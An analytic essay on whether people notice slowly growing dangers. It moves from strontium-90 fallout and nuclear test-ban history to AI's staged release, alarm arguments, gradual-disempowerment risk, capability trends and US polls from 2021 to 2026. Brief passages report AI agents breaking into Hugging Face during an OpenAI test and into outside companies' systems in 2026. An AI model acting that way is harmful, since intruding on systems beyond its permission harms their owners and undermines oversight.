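The best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth*, an account by the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, states that the survey shared these findings with President John F. Kennedy and the Senate, which led to the treaty of 1963. The dates rule this out. Children lose their first baby teeth at about six, so

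1963 + 6 = 1969

and nobody could have measured the teeth of children born in 1963 until six years after the treaty. In 1963 the survey had evidence of a smaller rise. Its first results, from November 1961, covered children born up to the mid-1950s and showed levels roughly tripling. Eric Reiss, Louise's husband, presented the research in testimony to the Senate in favour of the treaty, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* records. That could have helped to win votes for ratification, but by then the negotiators had finished.

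Even so, the survey was part of a wider effort that clearly got politicians' attention. Government laboratories and consumer groups were publishing strontium levels in milk, and mothers joined demonstrations for a test ban. Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood" when he announced the treaty on television in July 1963.

This case counts heavily against the claim that slow harms go unnoticed. Strontium-90 built up a little each year, and people became alarmed even though nobody could see or taste it. The formula for shifting baselines helps to explain why. Strontium-90 hardly existed on Earth before 1945, so the natural reference point was zero and stayed there. Any amount in a tooth was an excess, and the gap people saw was the whole accumulated total, r × t, rather than r × L. People also knew who was causing the fallout. Antibiotic resistance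 has also grown slowly while laboratories tracked it, but a rise from 15% to 20% of infections isn't naturally compared with zero, and the news about it rarely concerns a particular healthy child.

Alarm was, if anything, large relative to the harm. At its peak in 1963, fallout gave the average person about a twentieth of the radiation dose that comes from natural sources. Worldwide, that could still mean many thousands of cancers, and scientists argued fiercely about the number. People responded to measured exposure long before anyone could measure the illness. Researchers are still using leftover teeth from the survey to look for effects on health, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth* (2021).

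But this is not a clean test of how people respond to a slow harm, because the *Lucky Dragon* had already put fallout in the news and fear of nuclear war was rising at the same time. Without Bravo, far fewer parents might have sent their children's teeth to a laboratory.

### The moratorium and the treaty

American opinion turned against nuclear testing quickly. In 1956 the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, and only about a quarter of Americans agreed. In the spring of 1957, 63% said the United States should stop testing if every other country did. That condition made the 1957 question easier to agree with, so the gap overstates the change. By late 1959, according to Boyer, 77% wanted to continue the moratorium then in force.

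The Soviet Union had announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain stopped that autumn, after rushing to finish their own, and the three countries opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. The talks stalled over underground tests. Scientists could mistake a small explosion for an earthquake on a seismometer, and American scientists calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government regarded them as spies.

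On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began testing again, and in October it set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. By early 1962 about two-thirds of Americans wanted the United States to resume atmospheric tests, and it did so in April. The two powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year. People were still concerned about fallout, but within months rivalry between the two powers outweighed that concern, as it had outweighed the desire for international control in 1946.

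In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted a test ban afterwards, but they still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and reached an agreement in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

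Historians differ over who deserves credit for the moratorium and the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), uses government records to argue that protest pushed reluctant leaders into both. Boyer also gives public fear a crucial role. The timing suggests that fear wasn't enough, since support for a ban was already very high in 1959 but the treaty came only in 1963. Fear of fallout explains why leaders were negotiating about tests, but the Cuban crisis and the decision to drop inspections better explain why they reached agreement when they did.

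The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also required little sacrifice from the United States or the Soviet Union. It allowed underground tests, so both countries could keep their arsenals and continue developing weapons while strontium levels in milk fell.

### More tests, less attention

The table gives the number of nuclear tests before and after the treaty was signed, based on official American, Russian and French records and researchers' estimates for other countries.

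| Country | To 5 August 1963 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States (including joint tests with Britain) | about 330 | about 720 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain alone | 21 | 0 |
| France | 8 | 202 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |

About 70% of all nuclear tests took place after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair because the earlier period includes almost three years of moratorium, but the American average also rose, from about 18 tests a year up to 1963 to about 25 a year from then until 1992. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

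Public attention to nuclear war soon fell sharply. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16% did in 1964. In a 1969 poll that Boyer cites, 63% listed Vietnam among the top two or three problems and 2% listed the danger of nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 when only 25 attended. Spencer Weart's *Nuclear Fear* (1988) traces a similar decline in press coverage and argues that some of the anxiety later moved to nuclear power stations.

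The drop in fear was partly reasonable. The treaty reduced fallout, so people were right to stop worrying about their children's milk. The danger of war is harder to judge, because arsenals kept growing while relations between the two powers improved. Boyer concedes that the drop in fear had "a certain rational basis", but he also gives other reasons for it. Treaties looked like progress, experts explained that the weapons deterred war, the government promoted peaceful atomic energy, and protesters turned their energy to the Vietnam War. Above all, the tests no longer produced anything people could see or measure at home.

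This is partly normalization. As testing grew more frequent, a practice that had brought thousands into the streets became routine. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly, so people can get used to a danger that doesn't arrive gradually. The normalization also followed a partial success, as happened with spray cans and with MRSA in British hospitals.

Governments acted on nuclear weapons in these years even though few voters were paying attention. They agreed a treaty against the spread of the weapons in 1968 and loose limits on missiles in 1972. Boyer quotes an arms-control researcher who noted in 1967 that no weapons system had yet been dismantled except to make way for a newer one.

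### Protest returns, and so does talk of testing

Public alarm about nuclear weapons returned in the early 1980s, after nearly two decades of quiet. President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war set off a campaign to freeze the making and testing of weapons, and in June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York. Boyer counts this as the third wave of nuclear fear, after those of 1945 and the late 1950s. People who had lived with the arsenals for decades became frightened again because the politics had changed, not because a new type of bomb had suddenly appeared, so getting used to a danger need not be permanent.

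The last American test was in September 1992, and in 1996 governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it but has never ratified it, and it is still not in force. Even so, only North Korea has announced a nuclear test since 1998.

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed. The Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and listeners couldn't tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. The energy secretary soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch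 up.

After three decades without American tests, people have come to expect none, and a president's ambiguous sentence was enough to set off an argument around the world. That expectation encourages restraint, but it protects less well against tests that nobody can see. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to allegations that China is testing in secret, using the muffling method that troubled negotiators in 1959. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the United States was pressing China to allow visits to each other's nuclear sites. The inspection problem that defeated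 the Baruch Plan and kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty is still unsolved.

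## Does releasing AI step by step inform people or make them complacent?

AI companies choose, at least partly, how fast new systems reach the public, whereas nobody chose how fast the ozone layer thinned or bacteria became resistant. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defends gradual release as a safety measure. But if people overlook dangers that grow slowly, as in the story of the boiling frog, gradual release helps the danger go unnoticed.

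### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four uses the company feared: misleading news stories, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company admitted that it wasn't sure withholding the full version was right, and that other researchers could build their own copy. It hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the implications, and it asked governments to measure how fast AI's abilities were growing.

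Some critics thought the fears were overblown. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

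OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The full model came out in November, and OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but couldn't know of every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

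One of OpenAI's reasons for the final GPT-2 release looks a lot like a moving baseline. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the medium-sized model from May had scored 6.07, so the full model's score was 0.84 higher than that model's and only 0.19 higher than the next largest's. For a single decision, it makes sense to compare a model with what is already public, because the difference is the extra harm the release can do. But a company that makes only this comparison can approve a very large total change through a series of small steps.

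In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the GPT-2 episode differently, as an example of treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" when the company expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can) to arrive in one jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a blunter version of the sentence that uses the word "disproportionate", so OpenAI may have toned it down.

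Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later left OpenAI, publicly objected to the post. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage said the caution over GPT-2 had nothing to do with expecting a jump, and that releasing it in stages was exactly the policy OpenAI now recommended. He also thought the post treated worries as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

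Brundage seems right about the history, since OpenAI's 2019 posts discuss misuse and don't mention a leap to AGI. The nine quiet months don't show that the caution was unnecessary, because for most of that time few people could use the strongest version, and even that version often drifted into nonsense. The feared uses arrived with better models. In 2024 OpenAI reported closing accounts that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used for covert propaganda. Still, a warning about a weak model is easy to mock later, and OpenAI itself ended up citing this one as an example of excess.

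### The case for small steps

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in successive steps so that society can learn from each. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, and the 2025 post together make an argument with five premises:

1. A gradual transition is better than a sudden one, because people and governments get time to understand AI, try it out, adapt the economy and pass regulation.
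2. Mistakes are cheap now, so people can work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".
3. Experience beats theory, since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
4. Lessons carry over, so that studying the current system helps to make the next one safe.
5. The company will change course if the dangers of releasing models come to outweigh the benefits, for example by limiting a model to trusted users.

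Releasing AI step by step can teach a company how its systems fail, which is different from teaching the public to live with them. There is decent evidence that companies learn this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let some users back in. But those users were inside the company, so the public had no chance to adapt.

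The boiling frog story casts doubt only on whether the public learns from step-by-step release. Releasing AI gradually also gives governments more time to pass regulation, which helps if they use it. With antibiotics in animal feed, some governments did, and others waited forty years.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ little, but he doubted that OpenAI's next systems would be that similar to its last. OpenAI's own writing gives his doubt some support. In its 2025 post, the company calls insights from earlier models useful "but not definitive" for later ones. In its 2023 text, it expected even a transition that starts slowly to go quickly in its final stages, when the stakes are highest. Large changes between releases would then come at the point where small steps are most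 important. To deal with this, OpenAI proposed in 2023 that AI developers coordinate to slow down at critical points, which no company can do alone.

Release steps can also be hard to reverse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service and planned to release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years.

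### When calm is correct

People may be calm about AI because it hasn't changed their lives much. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. It distinguishes new methods, such as a better language model, from the products companies build with them and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use, which spreads slowly.

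They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. One company's tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One flaw was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it.

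If this is right, someone who compares this year with last year and feels no alarm is not making a mistake, much like people who worried less about CFCs in 1984 because scientific estimates of ozone loss had fallen. Governments can also regulate harms as they appear. After automated trading contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading.

The view has two weak points. First, it assumes that the risks come from use, but the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved. Second, many of the brakes on adoption that the essay relies on exist because people were once alarmed. The United States began to regulate medical devices seriously in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women. Calm about AI in hospitals is reasonable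 partly because of that alarm, and nothing comparable slows a fraudster who adopts a new model the day it appears.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that AGI could destroy humanity, expects people to stay calm about it even if they shouldn't. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In a group, everyone tries to look calm while checking the others, who are doing the same.

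Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He says AI will produce only ambiguous signs, like smoke without an alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, and they were partly right. People can respond the same way to every later milestone. Insiders are no better at reading the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.

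This argument often appears alongside the frog story, but it doesn't depend on how fast the danger develops. The smoke came in at the same rate for students who were alone and students in groups, so the presence of other people explains why they behaved differently.

Part of Yudkowsky's forecast now looks wrong. He expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep writing articles against worries about AI risk until very near the end. But in 2023 OpenAI wrote, "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential." That same year Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak openly about the risks. Although such fears had become respectable, the companies kept building AI.

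Grace (2021), a reply by the researcher Katja Grace, disputes the psychology. Real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually builds without any alarm, as one person asks whether something smells odd, another agrees, and somebody goes to look. Fear of embarrassment makes this slower than it should be but doesn't stop it. Her examples include concern about the ozone layer and the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set limits on genetic engineering.

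The ozone dates fit this account well, since Americans gave up spray cans because of a calculation, before the ozone hole was discovered. But some of the evidence on alarms comes from one month of tweets by people who were ignoring them, and the historical examples are all risks that someone eventually worried about.

Grace's most useful point is that people build alarms. A bell empties a school because an authority decided long ago that it means "leave", when nobody had to look frightened to make that rule. People can also commit in advance to act on a certain sign, and Grace suggests they do this when they fear they will ignore a gradual danger, like the mythical frog in slowly heated water.

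### Noticing and still not stopping

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, which Kasirzadeh calls a boiling frog scenario, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses wear down institutions and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

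People could easily miss such a danger, because experts classify each harm as an "ethical" or "social" risk and reserve the word "existential" for superintelligence. The danger resembles a creeping crisis, in which small events foreshadow a large one. But Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to tell how close a society is to it or what evidence would show that the society is safe.

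Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to rebel or a single jump in ability.

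Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop this, and answer "Not necessarily." Their main reason is that each remedy depends on something the process is weakening. Voters might use the state to protect wages, for instance, but companies with growing wealth would be lobbying the same state. People could therefore notice the danger and be unable to stop it, like Goltz's intact frog in the closed pot, which felt the heat but could not get out. The paper also suggests that if the economy booms and everyone gets a comfortable income, people may not notice that their influence is shrinking.

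The argument is theoretical and depends on AI outcompeting people at nearly everything, but it does suggest a fixed baseline. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the US economy at around 60% for over a century, so anyone who compared later figures with that one could see a long decline.

These accounts lead to different remedies, and running them together as "complacency" hides that.

| What blocks a response | Who sees the danger | What might help |
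|---|---|---|
| A moving idea of normal | Few people | Records and fixed reference points |
| Fear of looking foolish | Many people, privately | An authority, or a sign agreed in advance |
| Competition and dependence | Many people, openly | Limits that bind all competitors before dependence sets in |

Iterative deployment provides information, which helps mostly in the first case. It may make the third problem worse, because each release gives more people and businesses a reason to depend on AI.

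### Is AI progress gradual?

The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose people compare today's AI with the AI of a year and a half ago. By the r × L formula the gap they notice is

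14 × 1.5 = 21 points

That is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody has measured the lag for AI, so 1.5 years is a guess. I made the guess shorter than the two to eight years that Moore and colleagues found for weather because people replace their AI tools often. With a lag of five years, the gap would be 70 points.

Now suppose progress doubles to 28 points a year. After t years at the new rate, for t up to 1.5, the gap is

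28t + 14(1.5 − t) = 21 + 14t

It grows from 21 to 42 points over a year and a half, then levels off. The 42 is only illustrative, because the doubling is an assumption. But researchers are studying acceleration, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has published an assessment of how much AI research and development is speeding up at Anthropic. If progress is speeding up like this across the industry, AI should seem more surprising than it did two years ago, even to people with short memories.

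The rate of progress has changed before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Gains also come in uneven steps. Three months after o1-mini, OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points higher, while the next two record-holders added only about 2 points each, which is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model.

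How smooth progress looks also depends on the scale. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of this measure, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. Progress then looks roughly like a straight line, whereas without the logarithm it curves steeply upwards. This again raises the question of whether the public perceives ratios or amounts, which the benchmarks can't settle.

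The inputs are certainly growing steadily. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year and say that such growth could produce anything from steady to exponential gains in ability. They think a series of transformative changes is more likely than a single leap.

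OpenAI's first premise depends on how fast AI progresses compared with lawmaking. If a law takes two years to go from first draft to taking effect, AI would gain 28 points in that time at the recent rate, or 56 at double that rate. Regulators would be writing rules for systems much less capable than the ones the rules would govern.

Public awareness of AI can jump even when the technology improves gradually. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, built on a model only modestly better than ones OpenAI had been selling to programmers for months. By one estimate, it had 100 million users two months later. Awareness jumped because anyone could now type a question into a free web page. OpenAI calls the launch a Rorschach test, since people who expected AGI to come suddenly thought it harmful, while people who expected gradual progress thought it a chance to learn.

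The mathematics results of 2026 were abrupt for another reason. A problem is either open or solved, so steadily improving systems can fail at it for years and then succeed overnight. Data on whether a lake froze gave people in Liu's experiments the same impression of a break in a smooth trend. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues list it with hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts and a proposed proof of a well-known conjecture about quantum computers.

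The argument's claim that AI is gradual is therefore only half true. Scores have risen fairly evenly for stretches of a year or two, but people see AI through launches and solved problems, which come in jumps. Companies have some control over the size of those jumps. When a company uses its best models internally for months before releasing them, as OpenAI did with its long-task model, the public's picture of AI falls behind and then has to catch up all at once.

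## Public opinion on AI, 2021 to 2026

If people get used to a danger that arrives gradually, their worry about AI should have fallen as they encountered more of it. Their worry should have risen if they instead went through what psychologists call sensitization, in which each exposure makes people react more strongly.

A flat trend in worry is harder to interpret. If people judged AI only against what they had recently become used to, their worry would stay level while AI improved at a steady rate, and rise if progress sped up.

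Few polls can test these predictions. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. Combining polls by different firms doesn't solve the problem. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov (2026) they were concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The same month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a third figure. The 28-point gap between the YouGov and Quinnipiac results doesn't show a rise of that size in six months, because a person can worry about a potential threat without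 worrying that it will kill everyone. Measuring a trend requires one pollster to ask the same question more than once.

### One jump, then a plateau

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the share who were more concerned, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

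| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points. According to Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), the question's wording has been the same since December 2022. The 2021 version began with an explanation that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable.

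The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch and found hardly any change. By the following August, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen by 14 points, while the share who were equally concerned and excited had fallen by ten and the share who were more excited had fallen by five. The more concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, although AI kept improving. This fits neither normalization, which predicts that concern will fall, nor sensitization, which predicts that it will rise.

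Concern stayed flat overall but moved in opposite directions by age. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell every year from 2023, by a total of 12 points, which is consistent with normalization. Among adults under 30, it rose by 13 points over the same period, and the share who were more excited than concerned is now 11%, down from 25% in 2021. The margins of error for single age groups are wider than 1.8 points, so small year-to-year changes could be chance, but these two shifts are probably too large for that.

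Pew's question also measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who became less worried about AI but lost excitement faster could move into the "more concerned" group.

### Fear of extinction fell and came back

YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race measures only worry. YouGov first asked it in April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 adults, just after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause in some AI development. The poll mentioned the letter's warning of "profound risks" before asking about extinction, and critics thought this might have frightened people into saying they were concerned. So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people that month, which left out the warning and also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

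Gallup and Quinnipiac University have also repeated general questions about AI's harms. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results of its yearly survey with Bentley University, and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has published its own trends. The table shows these series beside YouGov's, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| What people said | Pollster | Readings |
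|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% Apr 2023, 36% late 2024, 37% Mar 2025, 43% Jun 2025, 45% Apr 2026 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% Dec 2024, 40% Mar 2025, 47% Jun 2025, 46% Apr 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% 2023, 31% 2025, 39% 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% Apr 2025, 55% Mar 2026, 53% Sep 2026 |
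| Concerned about losing own job, hours or pay to AI (workers) | YouGov | 35% Jul 2023, 34% Aug 2024, 35% Jun 2025, 36% Apr 2026 |
| Concerned that AI may make own job obsolete (workers) | Quinnipiac | 24% May 2023, 21% Apr 2025, 30% Mar 2026 |

The late-2024 figure on extinction comes from a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported. The March 2025 poll had a sample of 1,132 and a margin of 4 points, according to YouGov (2025), and the April 2026 poll had 1,099 and a margin of 3.8. For the difference between those two polls, the margin is

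√(4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.5 points

The rise from 37% to 45% is larger than the noise, so it is probably real. The two-point rise between June 2025 and April 2026 could easily be noise.

Fear of extinction therefore fell by about ten points after the spring of 2023 and then regained nearly all of them. Gallup's figures show the same pattern, though it asked a different question of different people. The fall fits normalization, since AI was improving and spreading while worry declined, but the recovery doesn't, because people kept encountering more AI. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that the "more harm" answer gained 11 points. The pattern looks more like Downs's account of attention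 to public problems, in which interest fades and occasionally revives.

Some of the rise in negative views of AI in Quinnipiac's polls may come from people who previously had no opinion. The share without an answer fell from 18% to 11% between 2025 and 2026, while the "more good" share fell only from 38% to 34%.

It is also hard to tell from the extinction answers how worried people are. In 2023, 25% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. Before hearing any particular cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction, almost as many as were concerned about AI. In another survey, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Many people therefore seem willing to say they are concerned about any catastrophe a pollster names. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who gives extinction a 1% chance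 could answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad, or "not very concerned" because it is unlikely. These problems affect the level of reported concern more than the trend, since the wording stayed the same.

### The autumn of 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September and October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and people in the industry issued a series of warnings.

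On questions that pollsters had asked before, concern about AI rose little or not at all in autumn 2026. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September with a margin of 3 points, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March. But if the August poll had the same margin, the change has a margin of about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure, published on 30 September, was two points lower than in March.

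Most of the more dramatic figures come from questions with no earlier results for comparison. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said this in a poll by the AP-NORC Center. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also describes the public as wanting to slow AI but not stop it. These polls are good evidence that most Americans would accept slower development, but they can't show that support has grown since 2023. That year, between 57% and 61% supported a six-month pause, depending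 on which of three wordings YouGov used.

The clearest change is among liberals. The share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Some of the rise among liberals may have come before the summer. In a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, covered in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

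Opinion on AI has split along political lines among people exposed to the same danger, as it has on climate change. Neither normalization nor sensitization predicts this split. AI is not yet as partisan an issue as climate change, however. In the summer of 2026, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 53% in the spring, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

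### Do people who use AI worry less?

If familiarity calms people, regular users of AI should worry less than people who avoid it, and on general questions they do. In Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly thought it would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad.

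The pattern was reversed for extinction. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Age probably explains part of this gap, because early users were often young, and 60% of adults under 30 had this fear, compared with 30% of those over 65. Still, people can evidently find AI useful and also fear its consequences.

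Neither comparison shows what using AI does to a person's opinions. People who dislike AI avoid it, so non-users would be more negative even if use changed nobody's mind. Annenberg's survey helps because it interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer. Between the two waves, the share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. These shifts don't necessarily show that users grew calmer and non-users more alarmed, because the groups didn't contain the same people each time, and the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253. A heavy user who already disliked AI and gave it up would make non-users look more negative and heavy users more positive without changing their mind. Across the whole panel, people's own answers fell by an average of 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

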